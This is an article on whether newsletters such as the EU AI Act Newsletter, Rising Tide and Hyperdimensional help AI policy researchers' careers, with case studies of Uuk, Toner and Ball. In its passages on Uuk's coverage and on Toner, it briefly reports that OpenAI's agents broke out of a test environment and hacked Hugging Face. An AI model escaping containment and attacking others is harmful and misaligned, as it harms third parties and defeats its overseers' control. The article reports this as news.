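# Newsletters and Substacks as a career strategy for AI policy researchers

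## What kinds of AI policy newsletter are there, and how do they differ?

AI policy covers the laws, government programmes and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers study AI or the policies that govern it, and advise the people who write those policies. Many also publish a newsletter, which they email to subscribers and which anyone can usually read on the web. Some say their newsletter got them a job, useful contacts or a reputation. They may be right, but successful authors are poor judges of what made them successful. Newsletters also differ so much that advice to start one could mean very different things.

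### What AI policy researchers do

Some of the work is research. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents to find out which AI goods and services the People's Liberation Army was trying to buy, according to *Letter from the Director* (2026) by CSET's executive director, Helen Toner. Much of the rest is talking to people. Toner told ChinaTalk in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that CSET staff seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET staff asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do it.

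Many of these researchers work for think tanks and universities, the others work for advocacy groups, companies and governments, and people move between these employers. Dean Ball, for instance, lists a university research centre, two think tanks and the White House science office among his employers in *About Projections*. Risto Uuk leads the EU policy work of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, while studying for a doctorate at the Belgian university KU Leuven, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*.

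Being known and trusted matters here because officials have so little time. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" stands for AI safety) is a former staff member's account of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. It cites an estimate by the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, that the average congressional staffer may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. This is one advocate's guess, but even if the true figure is ten times higher, a staffer would have at most five hours a year and would still have to choose whom to listen to. According to the account, large companies can hire former staffers as lobbyists, while groups without that money have to earn attention through persistence and credibility. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years.

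People used to place that trust mainly in institutions. Toner told ChinaTalk that she sees a trend "toward individual brands over institutional ones". She said some of her colleagues are eager to try it, while others, especially those who came from the intelligence community, dread the idea of going on Twitter.

### How a newsletter works

Readers subscribe to a newsletter with an email address and receive each new issue in their inbox, so the author does not depend on a social media feed to reach them. Most of the newsletters discussed here run on Substack, a platform that hosts newsletters, handles subscriptions and lets authors recommend one another. Authors who leave Substack can take their list of addresses with them. Ball started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in January 2024, the day after a think tank turned him down for a job. He explained in the Foundation for American Innovation's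 *One Down, Many To Go* (2024) that he wanted to write weekly "in a medium I alone controlled". Newsletter authors can publish without an editor's approval, but they also have no editor to catch their mistakes.

Past issues stay on the web as an archive, which over time becomes a dated public record of what the author thought.

Authors can charge for some or all of a newsletter. Every post on Hyperdimensional is free, and a paid subscription is a way to support the work. ChinaTalk, an outlet on China and technology, gives paying subscribers a weekly paywalled post and an ad-free podcast for $30 a month or $150 a year, according to its entry in the SideStack directory. A researcher who already has a salary and mostly wants officials to read the work has little reason to charge for it.

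Readers of one newsletter find others through its recommendations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* recommends five others, including the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which recommends four, including Uuk's. Ball's *Hyperdimensional* recommends twelve, and the research organisation Forethought recommends Toner's *Rising Tide*. A newsletter's growth therefore depends partly on what other authors think of it, which is a reason to take subscriber counts seriously. But those counts also include people who accepted a recommendation and never opened an issue.

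### Three ways it might help a career

The advice to write in public is common in this field. When ChinaTalk published a revised guide to early careers in policy in July 2025, its subtitle began with "why write". There are at least three mechanisms by which the advice could be true, and they predict different things:

1. **Learning.** An author with a deadline every week or two has to read widely and form views, and so gets better at the subject. If this is the main benefit, it should appear even when almost nobody reads the newsletter.

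2. **Contacts.** Readers write back, and the author has a reason to approach strangers. In that case the identity of the readers matters far more than their number, and 300 officials and researchers could be worth more than 30,000 casual subscribers.

3. **Visibility.** Employers and officials come across the author's work before they meet the author. This should help most where the author's name is on the work and the author does not already hold a prominent job.

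All three are hypotheses. It may instead be that the people who start newsletters are energetic and well connected, and would have done well anyway.

One small case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a newsletter's visibility from that of its writer's existing reputation. In November 2025, Friedland (2025), writing CSET's newsletter policy.ai, reported on a federal programme to export American AI. He summarised a proposal from one of Ball's Substack posts to let individual firms qualify through their existing partnerships, without having to form consortia. Publishing the post thus seems to have helped Ball's argument reach a briefing for policymakers. But Friedland introduced Ball as the former White House staffer who had drafted the original executive order, so his view would probably have been news wherever it appeared.

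### What readers can infer from each format

A digest selects and summarises news and other people's analysis. Uuk's newsletter for the Future of Life Institute is a clear example. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* opens with a Politico reporter's account of how talks on delaying the EU's AI law broke down. Readers can tell from a run of digests whether the author misses important developments, summarises them accurately and publishes on time. Uuk published twelve issues between 8 July and 15 December 2025, with no gap longer than 19 days. This is good evidence of reliability, but much weaker evidence that the author could weigh a contested question, because the format seldom requires it.

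Digests are also becoming easier to produce. The AI Policy Institute's *Your day in AI policy starts here* describes how AI Policy Daily began as an internal morning brief. The institute built a research pipeline, sent the results to friends, and then had an engineering and editing team turn it into a publication. As more organisations do this, compiling the news will be weaker evidence of the writer's ability. Choosing what matters and reporting it accurately should stay valuable for longer.

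In an essay newsletter, the author mainly makes their own arguments. Toner (2025), for example, published "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse" in *Rising Tide*. Readers can follow the reasoning, disagree with it and come back in two years to see how it held up. Essays therefore give better evidence of an author's judgement than the other formats do, whether that judgement is good or bad. At the end of his first year, Ball devoted a post largely to what he had got wrong. An uneven schedule also works better for essays than for news. Toner published three essays in the first five days of April 2025 and then roughly one post every three weeks until late July, the last by a guest.

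Some personal newsletters mix the two. Import AI, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes itself as a weekly based on detailed analysis of new research, in a description Zhong quotes when recommending it in *Ruiqi's Substack*. But in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) argued at length about the promise and danger of building systems that might develop their own successors, and included what the title calls "a singularity story". ChinAI, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, combines translations of Chinese writing on AI with Ding's comments. It shows readers that he knows the language and the sources well, which few competitors do.

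ChinaTalk is the main outlet built around interviews. Jordan Schneider founded it in 2017 and now runs it with a managing editor and three other writers and analysts. Interviewers show what they know through their questions. In the conversation with Toner, Schneider pressed her on whether good research is enough in Washington or needs "dark arts" behind it. The guest list is also evidence, since busy people decline most invitations. The interview format is the most direct test of the contacts hypothesis, because each interview is a meeting.

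In its sales pitch to potential advertisers, ChinaTalk claims that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it, and that more than two hundred subscribers work at the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. ChinaTalk is also unusually open about its funding on the same page, which lists past grants from Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, the think tank CSIS and others, and past sponsors including the AI companies Cognition and ElevenLabs. Readers can take this funding into account when ChinaTalk covers AI companies.

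AI Policy Bulletin works like a magazine. Reletter's directory entry, *AI Policy Bulletin Newsletter*, lists a managing editor, Nicky Lovegrove, and about ten other people, most of them researchers. A contributor gets a byline and an editor's approval without having to find subscribers or keep to a schedule. That approval shows readers that someone other than the author thought the piece worth publishing, though one article can't show persistence as an archive does. Outlets with a staff can also pay someone to find readers, which a researcher writing alone has to do in the evenings. *We're hiring a Head of Audience* (Hashim, 2026) advertised that job at Transformer, an AI journalism newsletter.

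The a16z AI Policy Brief comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Reletter's *a16z AI Policy Brief* lists the firm's head of government affairs and its chief legal and policy officer among the authors. One recent issue expanded on a pillar of the firm's roadmap for federal AI legislation. Officials have good reason to read the newsletter to find out where a large investor stands, but they learn little about the authors' independent judgement, since the authors are unlikely to argue against their employer's interests there.

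| Newsletter | Author | Publisher | Format | Frequency | Funding | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act Newsletter | Risto Uuk | Future of Life Institute | Digest | Every two weeks | Publisher | Over 45,000 subscribers (undated) |
| Rising Tide | Helen Toner | Personal | Essays | Irregular | — | — |
| Hyperdimensional | Dean Ball | Personal | Essays | About weekly (early 2026) | Voluntary subscriptions | Over 3,200 subscribers (December 2024) |
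| policy.ai | Alex Friedland, until November 2025 | CSET | Digest | Monthly until November 2025 | Publisher | — |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Laura Hiscott, Dan Hendrycks and others | Center for AI Safety | Digest | Every two weeks (November 2026) | Publisher | — |
| Import AI | Jack Clark | Personal | Research digest, essays, fiction | Weekly | — | — |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding | Personal | Translations with comments | About weekly | — | — |
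| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider and staff | ChinaTalk | Interviews and analysis | At least weekly | Subscriptions, grants, sponsors | Over 39,000 free subscribers (undated) |
| a16z AI Policy Brief | Policy and legal staff | Andreessen Horowitz | Company analysis and updates | Weekly | Publisher | — |
| AI Policy Bulletin | Many contributors | AI Policy Bulletin | Edited magazine | One or two articles a month | — | — |

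A dash means unknown. The audience column is the least reliable. Uuk's and ChinaTalk's figures, from a Tech Policy Press biography and SideStack respectively, are undated, and Ball's is nearly two years old. The frequency for AI Policy Bulletin differs from Reletter's "weekly" label because Reletter lists only 31 issues in about two years.

### Who owns the newsletter

Toner keeps Rising Tide separate from her job. In her description of the newsletter, which Newsletterly's *Helen Toner* reproduces, she introduces her work at CSET with the words "In my real job". An institutional newsletter goes out in an organisation's name, whoever writes it. Uuk's newsletter is somewhere in between, since every issue carries his name but the text introduces it as a newsletter by the Future of Life Institute.

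Someone who writes a newsletter for an institution works on it in paid hours, starts with the organisation's reputation and has colleagues to ask, but shares the visibility with them. Friedland's November 2025 issue of policy.ai listed nine press articles that quoted CSET staff, but none quoted him. That issue was also his last. In it, CSET's communications director thanked him and said that the newsletter would take a break, with the hope of resuming in 2026. In July 2026 the newsletter's web page still listed that issue as the newest and Friedland as the writer.

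AI Policy Weekly, the Center for AI Policy's digest of three developments per issue, started in December 2023 and ended when the organisation closed. Kraus told readers in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the Center was closing for lack of funding. The announcement dates from about the start of June 2025, because it mentioned a forthcoming podcast episode that the Center released on 7 June. The former staff member attributes the closure to hasty hiring, disagreements over direction and funders who set the bar for advocacy too high, and does not cite the newsletter's quality as a cause.

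Jakub Kraus, the main author, called the newsletter's future "uncertain" and said he hoped to keep writing for the same audience in a personal capacity. About a month later, subscribers received a post recommending a different newsletter, The Output. Reletter lists that post as the seventy-eighth and latest issue of *AI Policy Weekly*, still under the Center's name.

Kraus went to the legal and national security publication Lawfare on a journalism fellowship, then became an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, which publishes its own digest. His Lawfare biography, *Jakub Kraus*, names AI Policy Weekly, so he kept the experience and the credit although he didn't take the newsletter with him. The biography doesn't show whether they got him either job.

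## What have the EU AI Act Newsletter and Rising Tide done for their authors?

Risto Uuk and Helen Toner have used newsletters in nearly opposite ways. Uuk has spent years summarising other people's work on one law, the EU AI Act, in a newsletter his employer owns. Toner was already well known when she began publishing her own essays in April 2025, and she had stopped posting by spring 2026, some months after she began leading a think tank.

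### What Uuk publishes

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some uses, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and puts separate obligations on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it "the first-ever legal framework on AI". The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages and the EU has already postponed some of them. People who write newsletters about the Act benefit from this, because companies, lawyers and officials have to keep checking which rules apply and from when.

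*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 1 June 2026, is typical. It has six items of a paragraph each. Three appear under "Legislative Process":

- The Commission was asking for comments on its draft guidelines for deciding whether a system is high-risk.
- The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had published answers to common questions. It said it would use its formal powers where talks with companies proved insufficient.
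- A Polish parliamentary committee had adopted a draft bill to create a national AI regulator.

The other three appear under "Analyses". Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, explained in Lawfare which powers the AI Office would gain on 2 August, including fines of up to 3 percent of a company's global turnover. Sriya Gukal asked in The Regulatory Review whether "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI systems under official supervision, work. The third is the Future of Life Institute's own guide to the Act's transparency rules. Uuk gives no opinion on any of the six.

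The newsletter is most useful when read over several issues, as in the spring of 2026, when the EU was deciding whether to delay the rules for high-risk systems. On 24 March Uuk reported the first vote by members of the European Parliament, on 7 April the full Parliament's vote (569 to 45), on 4 May the collapse of talks with member states, and on 20 May a deal that moved the main deadline to December 2027. Someone who read only those four issues, at about nine minutes each, would have known what to tell a client or a minister. A diligent reader could have found all of this alone, though some of the reporting Uuk summarises is behind expensive paywalls, such as Politico's professional service.

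He published 38 issues between 27 May 2025 and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which came out on 24 November 2026, an average of one every 15 days. For *The EU AI Act Newsletter #100* (2026), on 20 April, he invited readers to ask him anything in the newsletter's Substack chat. At a fortnightly pace, reaching issue 100 would have taken almost four years.

The audience also grew. Tech Policy Press' undated biography of Uuk lists over 45,000 subscribers, and the institute's own biography listed over 50,000 in September 2026, so the first figure is probably older. According to the same page, the institute's general newsletter has more than 70,000 subscribers. Uuk's digest about a single law has over two thirds as many. Under issue 103, a commenter posted a long advertisement for hardware that would supposedly keep AI agents within the Act's rules. One spam comment is weak evidence, but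 the vendor evidently thought that people with compliance budgets were reading.

The newsletter has changed along with the law. In September 2026, a few weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the "Legislative Process" section became "Developments". By late November the Substack's title was "The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast".

### Uuk's career over the same years

Uuk worked on AI policy before he had this audience. According to his OECD biography, he researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission, worked on a World Economic Forum project about the economic future of AI, and supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The table below shows how five organisations have introduced him, one of them twice. The OECD biography is undated, but his job title in it suggests that it is the oldest.

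| Introduced by | Date | Job at the Future of Life Institute | Newsletter mentioned? | Website mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Undated | Policy Researcher | No | No |
| Universiteit Leiden | April 2024 | EU Research Lead | No | Yes |
| Tech Policy Press (biography) | Undated | Head of EU Policy and Research | Yes, over 45,000 subscribers | Yes |
| The Creative Process | Undated | Head of EU Policy and Research | Yes, "one of the most widely read" | No |
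| Future of Life Institute | September 2026 | Head of European Policy and Research | Yes, over 50,000 subscribers | No |
| Jahangir, for Tech Policy Press | October 2026 | Head of European Policy and Research | No | No |

The website deserves more attention than it usually gets. Universiteit Leiden's *Gianclaudio Malgieri on the AI Act on Luiza's Live Talks* (2024), a notice about an online panel, introduced Uuk as the developer of the AI Act Explorer, which it called the first platform for navigating the Act. The Explorer lets people browse the text of the law and is part of a larger website run by the institute. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the institute claimed that more than 60,000 professionals use the site's most popular resources every week. If that figure and the newsletter's subscriber count are both right, more people use the website in a week than subscribe to the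 newsletter. The website and the newsletter also send readers to each other, so it's hard to say how much of Uuk's standing comes from either.

Uuk's newsletter seems to have become a credential. The Creative Process, in *AI & The Future of Life with Risto Uuk*, cited it to tell podcast listeners why he was worth hearing. But when Jahangir (2026) interviewed him in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about who should pay when AI systems cause harm, he was introduced by his job title alone. The episode's other guest was Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Twelve days earlier, the newsletter had carried a German lawmaker's complaint that the EU was neglecting that question. Uuk would surely have known about the issue anyway, but summarising the news every fortnight is good preparation for an interview.

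It's much less clear that the newsletter got him promoted. The institute credits Uuk with contributing to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk (risks from the most capable models that could affect society at large). That work would be a good reason to promote him even if he had never written a newsletter. He also sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board, is working on a doctorate and has co-written a forthcoming book, *The AI Endgame*. The newsletter may have helped with any of these, but so may his other work.

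### Can an advocacy group report fairly on a law it helped shape?

One objection to the newsletter is that the Future of Life Institute, which helped shape the Act and still lobbies on it, also chooses which news about enforcement more than 50,000 people see. The institute is on the EU's register of lobbyists, and its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments on how the AI Office should enforce the Act.

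The objection can be tested by counting the items in issues 103 and 112 and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). Of the 18 items, six summarise journalism from outlets including Politico, Euractiv and the *New York Times*. Five come from EU institutions and four from outside researchers or think tanks. Two are by companies, with Anthropic explaining how it will watermark Claude's text and the privacy company Proton explaining what the Act means for businesses. Only one is by the institute. On this count, Uuk is not using the newsletter mainly to circulate his employer's views.

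The institute's own material is also easy to recognise. Each issue opens by naming the institute as publisher. Issue 101 featured a new version of the Explorer, labelled as "built and maintained by the Future of Life Institute" and as still a test version. Issue 78, in May 2025, led with an argument by Uuk and Sten Tamkivi about how Europe could make its AI industry competitive by cutting red tape, and the summary named both men. Each issue's opening line doesn't mention that the institute lobbies on the law. The audio version's description mentions "policy engagement" and gives the lobbying register number, but few email subscribers will look there.

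It is more troubling that none of the 18 items mainly argues that the Act is too strict, though plenty of companies and politicians think so. In issue 112, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complains that enforcement isn't good enough, and Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish fund Sitra calls for the Act to be implemented effectively. Issue 109 covers critics of the watermarking rules through an article in which experts rebut the critics' arguments. Issue 115, which isn't included in the count, summarises an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules on advanced AI in full.

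This could reflect either bias or the news at the time. Issue 112 came out after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a neutral editor would also have found many people calling for tougher enforcement that month. Opponents of strict rules do appear in other issues. In February 2026, Uuk led with industry groups that wanted the planned simplification of the Act to go further, alongside civil society organisations that opposed it. Three issues are too few to tell. A proper test would compare a year of the newsletter with everything published about the Act that year, and nobody seems to have done one.

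The newsletter seems reliable about events but less so about the balance of opinion. Readers can follow a link to check whether Uuk has summarised an article fairly, but they can't see the articles he left out. Anyone advising a government or a company would benefit from reading at least one source with different sympathies. Uuk also has a personal reason to be careful, since subscribers who caught him slanting the news would think less of both him and the institute.

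### Rising Tide

Toner became known without a newsletter. She had been at CSET since its founding in 2019, and that June she testified before a congressional commission on China. Over the next few years she wrote or co-wrote articles for *Foreign Affairs*, *Scientific American*, *TIME* and others. She was on OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and she left the board soon afterwards. In 2024 she gave a TED talk, and *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

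Toner opened Rising Tide with three essays. In the first, published on 1 April 2025, she argued that even "long" forecasts for advanced AI had become startlingly short, since they now put human-level AI in the 2030s. In the second, she asked whether people can steer AI systems at all, as a separate question from where they should steer them. In the third, she introduced "adaptation buffers", the time between when an AI system first gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes cheap and widely available. She proposed that governments use this time to prepare defences, which she considered "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

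In text reproduced by Newsletterly, she describes the newsletter as "intermittent thoughts" about getting through the arrival of extremely advanced AI. CSET would have been an awkward place to publish them. She told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community, which takes the prospect of such systems seriously, but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. CSET builds its reports on data, and there is little data on systems that don't exist yet. In a personal newsletter she could speculate without suggesting that CSET's researchers had tested her ideas or agreed with them.

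The two kinds of work still overlapped. Her essay of 30 June 2025, "Unresolved debates about the future of AI", discussed AI improving AI. In July she and her CSET colleagues held a workshop on automating AI research, and in January 2026 Axios covered the resulting report. Organisations usually plan workshops well ahead, so the essay more likely drew on her work at CSET than led to the research.

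On 2 September 2025, five months after the first essay, Toner became CSET's interim executive director. In CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, the dean of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service said she had been "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up". The dean was praising six years of work inside the organisation, which a few months of essays could hardly have replaced. She was still interim director when she testified before a Senate committee on 22 April 2026. By August, her CSET profile no longer included the word "interim".

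Rising Tide, however, slowed down. Toner wrote seven essays between April and June 2025, but in May 2026 Newsletterly listed the newsletter as inactive, with its latest post five months old, which would date that post to about December 2025. If so, she posted at least once as interim director and then stopped for several months.

Lack of time is the obvious explanation. She told Fast Company, in an interview quoted in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*, that she was leading a 50-person organisation with research, data, operations and external affairs teams. She may also have needed the newsletter less. As director she could have CSET work on the subjects she covered there, and she told ChinaTalk that she was hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI systems and hoped to do more in that area. She could also reach bigger audiences elsewhere. After the Hugging Face hack,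 she argued in *Fortune* on 28 July 2026 that governments must oversee the AI systems companies use internally as well as the ones they release, an argument she might have published in Rising Tide a year earlier. CSET promoted the article on its website.

### Whose reputation grows

CSET staff were divided over the shift towards individual brands that Toner described to ChinaTalk, and both sides had a point. Jordan Schneider, her interviewer, said he could now code in two hours the kind of data visualisation he used to think required CSET's staff and budget. If one person with AI tools can do that, a well-known researcher needs an institution less than before. Toner replied with examples of work that still takes a team, including the analysis of Chinese military procurement and a system CSET's data staff had built to recognise, across a huge body of text, that "Google London" and "DeepMind"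 both refer to Google. Even a researcher who can produce such results alone will usually struggle to check them.

Schneider also worried that an organisation comfortable for careful researchers has a different culture from one that's good at political fighting, and that the two don't mix. Toner didn't accept that those were the only choices. She said CSET was looking for ways to keep its work factual and in good faith while adapting to how people now get information, and was considering making videos.

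Toner's case suggests that personal and institutional brands can support each other, at least for someone senior. CSET's website lists dozens of her interviews and articles, nearly always under the name "CSET's Helen Toner", so her fame brings attention to CSET and its name makes her more credible. Her newsletter plays a small part in this. ChinaTalk, itself a newsletter, introduced her as someone "who substacks at Rising Tide", but her CSET profile lists *Foreign Affairs*, the *Economist* and *TIME* without mentioning Rising Tide. The EU AI Act Newsletter plays a larger part for Uuk, whose employer advertises its subscriber count in his biography.

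Toner's essays also tend to get more likes on Substack than Uuk's issues. Eleven of the twelve issues Uuk published in the second half of 2025 got between 11 and 24 likes, and the other, "Pause the AI Act?", got 163. Each of the seven essays Toner published in her first three months got at least 56, and "Unresolved debates" got 350. Toner's subscriber count isn't public, but her list would have to be enormous for its size alone to explain the gap. More likely, people click "like" on an argument they want to endorse, but read a digest and get on with their work. Likes are also a poor guide to what matters for policy, since the adaptation buffers essay came only fifth of the seven.

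Uuk's newsletter has probably made him better known among people who work on the Act than his job alone would have, because tens of thousands of them see his name every fortnight. Toner's probably added little to her already large reputation, though it gave her somewhere to publish ideas that CSET wouldn't have published. Neither case can show that a newsletter gets anyone hired, because both authors already had jobs in AI policy. Showing that would require a case in which someone started a newsletter before getting a job in the field.

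## Can a newsletter start a career in AI policy?

Dean Ball started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, before he had a job in AI policy. Fifteen months later he was working at the White House, and he now runs a team at OpenAI. If a newsletter has made anyone's career in this field, it is probably his. But Ball had already spent ten years in and around think tanks, so it is hard to tell how much the newsletter added.

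### From a rejection to OpenAI

By the summer of 2023 Ball had decided to become a full-time writer on AI policy. He feared that governments would use AI as a pretext to control computing, he explained in a retrospective that the Foundation for American Innovation republished. That September he wrote a paper on AI and political theory for a small conference, which later became one of his first public essays on AI. He kept writing op-eds and talked about jobs with think tank executives he knew. One job looked very promising until 8 January 2024, when the think tank turned him down. He launched Hyperdimensional the next day with 40 subscribers.

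By 19 December he had published 58 posts, about one every six days, and had over 3,200 subscribers. That is eighty times as many as he started with, but less than a tenth of the audience for Uuk's digest.

Ball got his first AI policy job well before most of that growth, when Hyperdimensional was less than three months old. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, a non-profit whose board he sits on, announced that he would join the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, at the start of April 2024.

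Dean W. Ball had a salary when he started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, which matters to anyone thinking of resigning to start one. He said in his launch post that he was working on state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, and he was still there when Mercatus hired him. People sometimes tell his story as a leap of faith instead. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told listeners in the episode *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that Ball "quit his job" to write about AI full time.

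Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, became part of his job at the Mercatus Center. Nine of the ten latest commentary pieces on the center's *Dean W. Ball* page are Hyperdimensional posts. He became better known during 2024 for criticising SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Labenz was impressed that Ball softened his criticism as legislators revised the bill, which the governor later vetoed.

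After the presidential election that November, Ball published a post about what he thought the government should do about AI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people he knew who were joining the new administration then got in touch. He met Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, through them and others, and Kratsios asked whether he would like to work in government. The paperwork for the job took months.

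Ball joined the office in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk. His main task was to draft the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, which came out on 23 July. He later wrote on Hyperdimensional that he was far from the sole author, but that he "did hold the pen" from blank page to finished document. On 11 August he left for a senior fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation (*Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025) and went back to posting weekly. He gave two reasons for leaving in a *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He thought he would be only a "b plus" at implementing the plan, and he missed being able to try out ideas in public. Labenz mentioned another reason, that Ball and his wife were expecting their first child.

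In June 2026, Dean Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as head of Strategic Futures. This small new team works on policy for the most advanced AI and on how OpenAI governs itself. OpenAI had approached him. He said that he would still publish two or three Hyperdimensional posts a month and that nobody at the company would approve or edit them, though he might have to stay silent about lawsuits and confidential plans. He also has a book due from Penguin Press in 2027. In August he launched a separate blog for his team with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He still held the job in October, when The Harvard Crimson covered a lecture he gave at Harvard in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

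### How much of this was the newsletter?

Ball wrote in *How I Work*, an April 2025 post on Hyperdimensional, that he started writing about AI policy and "sent that writing to many people until one of them hired me". He also worried in the post that his career was not a template worth following.

He was right to worry, because few newcomers start with his background. He had spent six years at the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, where he rose from intern to deputy director of state and local policy. He then ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, which had over $20 million in assets, before moving to Hoover. He had written for *National Review* and *National Affairs*. He also knew what think tanks wanted, because he had sat in on meetings where executives discussed their scholars without them present.

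Still, he had nearly all of that on 8 January 2024, and it wasn't enough to get the job he wanted. By April he had written roughly a dozen more pieces and had a research fellowship. Most of his earlier work had been managing other people's research, so a weekly newsletter showed that he could produce his own. Mercatus may also have been unusually receptive, since its chairman, the economist Tyler Cowen, has blogged since 2003.

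On the other hand, one rejection doesn't show that he couldn't have found a job through his network. He had come close to what he called a "dream job" without any newsletter, and another three months of asking around might have turned up a different one. Judging by the dates, I think the newsletter just got him his first job sooner, and he would probably have found some AI policy job before long without it.

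The White House job is easier to trace to a particular post, but harder to repeat. The people who got in touch already knew Ball, and his politics suited the new administration. Ball said he would have published much the same post if Kamala Harris had won, but it probably would not have led to a job in her White House.

The newsletter probably helped Ball more once he was in government. He advises people to work out most of their policy ideas before they join, because they won't have time to develop any there. He wrote the first draft of the Action Plan in about his first two weeks, and he says the final version wasn't that different. More than a year of weekly essays must have been good preparation. This is the best evidence in his story that writing a newsletter makes someone better at policy work, rather than just better known.

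It also gave him a reason to approach strangers. Around the time of the launch, Ball messaged Labenz on Twitter to ask about an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's safety plans. Labenz thought it was a good question and subscribed early. By August 2025, he had interviewed Ball five times.

Dean Ball had both a newsletter and a White House job on his résumé by the time OpenAI approached him, and it is impossible to separate their effects. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) mentioned both. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, praised Ball's thinking about risk and governance, which anyone could read on Substack, but OpenAI doesn't approach most people who write good Substacks. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, Graves and Bodach (2026) listed his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, first among the ways he had shaped AI policy, ahead of the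 Action Plan. They had good reason to be generous, since they run the think tank where he was staying on as a non-resident senior fellow.

Jack Clark and Jeffrey Ding also had relevant skills before they started their newsletters. Clark was a technology journalist until 2016, when he joined OpenAI and started Import AI. The newsletter had little time to influence that move, and his reporting is a simpler explanation for it. He went on to lead OpenAI's policy work and co-found Anthropic. Ding was a doctoral student at Oxford when he started ChinAI in 2018, and he later joined the faculty of George Washington University. Universities hire political scientists mainly for their academic research, so ChinAI probably helped his reputation among policymakers more than it helped him get that job.

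### How Ball researches a post

Newcomers may find Ball's method easier to copy than his career. In Hyperdimensional he describes working backwards from the present, because someone who begins at the start of a subject's history gets bogged down in detail:

1. **Find a live debate.** He picks the best thinkers on each side, usually two sides, and studies what they believe and how their views have changed.
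2. **Listen to them.** Podcasts, lectures and interviews show him what each thinker finds obvious and what they think needs explaining.
3. **Trace their intellectual lineage.** He does the same for the people who influenced them, in less depth each time. On AI, this took him from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, to Sutskever's teacher Geoffrey Hinton and then to Hinton's teacher, Christopher Longuet-Higgins.
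4. **Look for a parallel** if a subject has no compelling thinkers. To think about governing AI agents, he studied how traffic law for cars emerged.
5. **Write once the research is done.** He waits until he has an angle, which can take a day or several months. He rarely outlines or rewrites, and takes difficulty in writing as a sign that he doesn't yet understand the topic.

He also learns in detail how things work, such as nuclear reactors or legal procedures, and reads trade publications but almost no opinion writing. About three quarters of his deep research is for pieces he plans to write, and the rest is exploratory.

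Studying the best version of each side before writing is worth copying even for someone with little time, because it helps prevent a confident essay that an expert can refute in one line. Skipping rewrites is riskier. Ball had a full-time research job when he described this method, and he let his subjects take over his idle hours too. He admits that for months he steered a huge share of his conversations towards tort liability, the law on who pays for harm. Someone who can only research on Saturday mornings will know less when they start writing, and should expect to revise more.

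### Where the advice conflicts

In *How to succeed on Substack*, a guest post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ozy Brennan writes that very few people should try to make a career of Substack, but that many should post occasionally, whenever they have something to say. Having to explain the same thing repeatedly is a good sign that a post is worth writing. The author can then save time by sending people a link, and strangers who come across the post may conclude that the author knows the subject, though a bad post can give them the opposite impression.

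Brennan advises people attempting the career to try to write every day at first, aim for two posts a week and never drop below one. Brennan considers it better to publish many imperfect posts than a few polished ones. Brennan also says that being widely hated can increase a professional's readership, because critics spread the word. That may be true, but it's a poor plan for a researcher who needs congressional staff from both parties to return calls.

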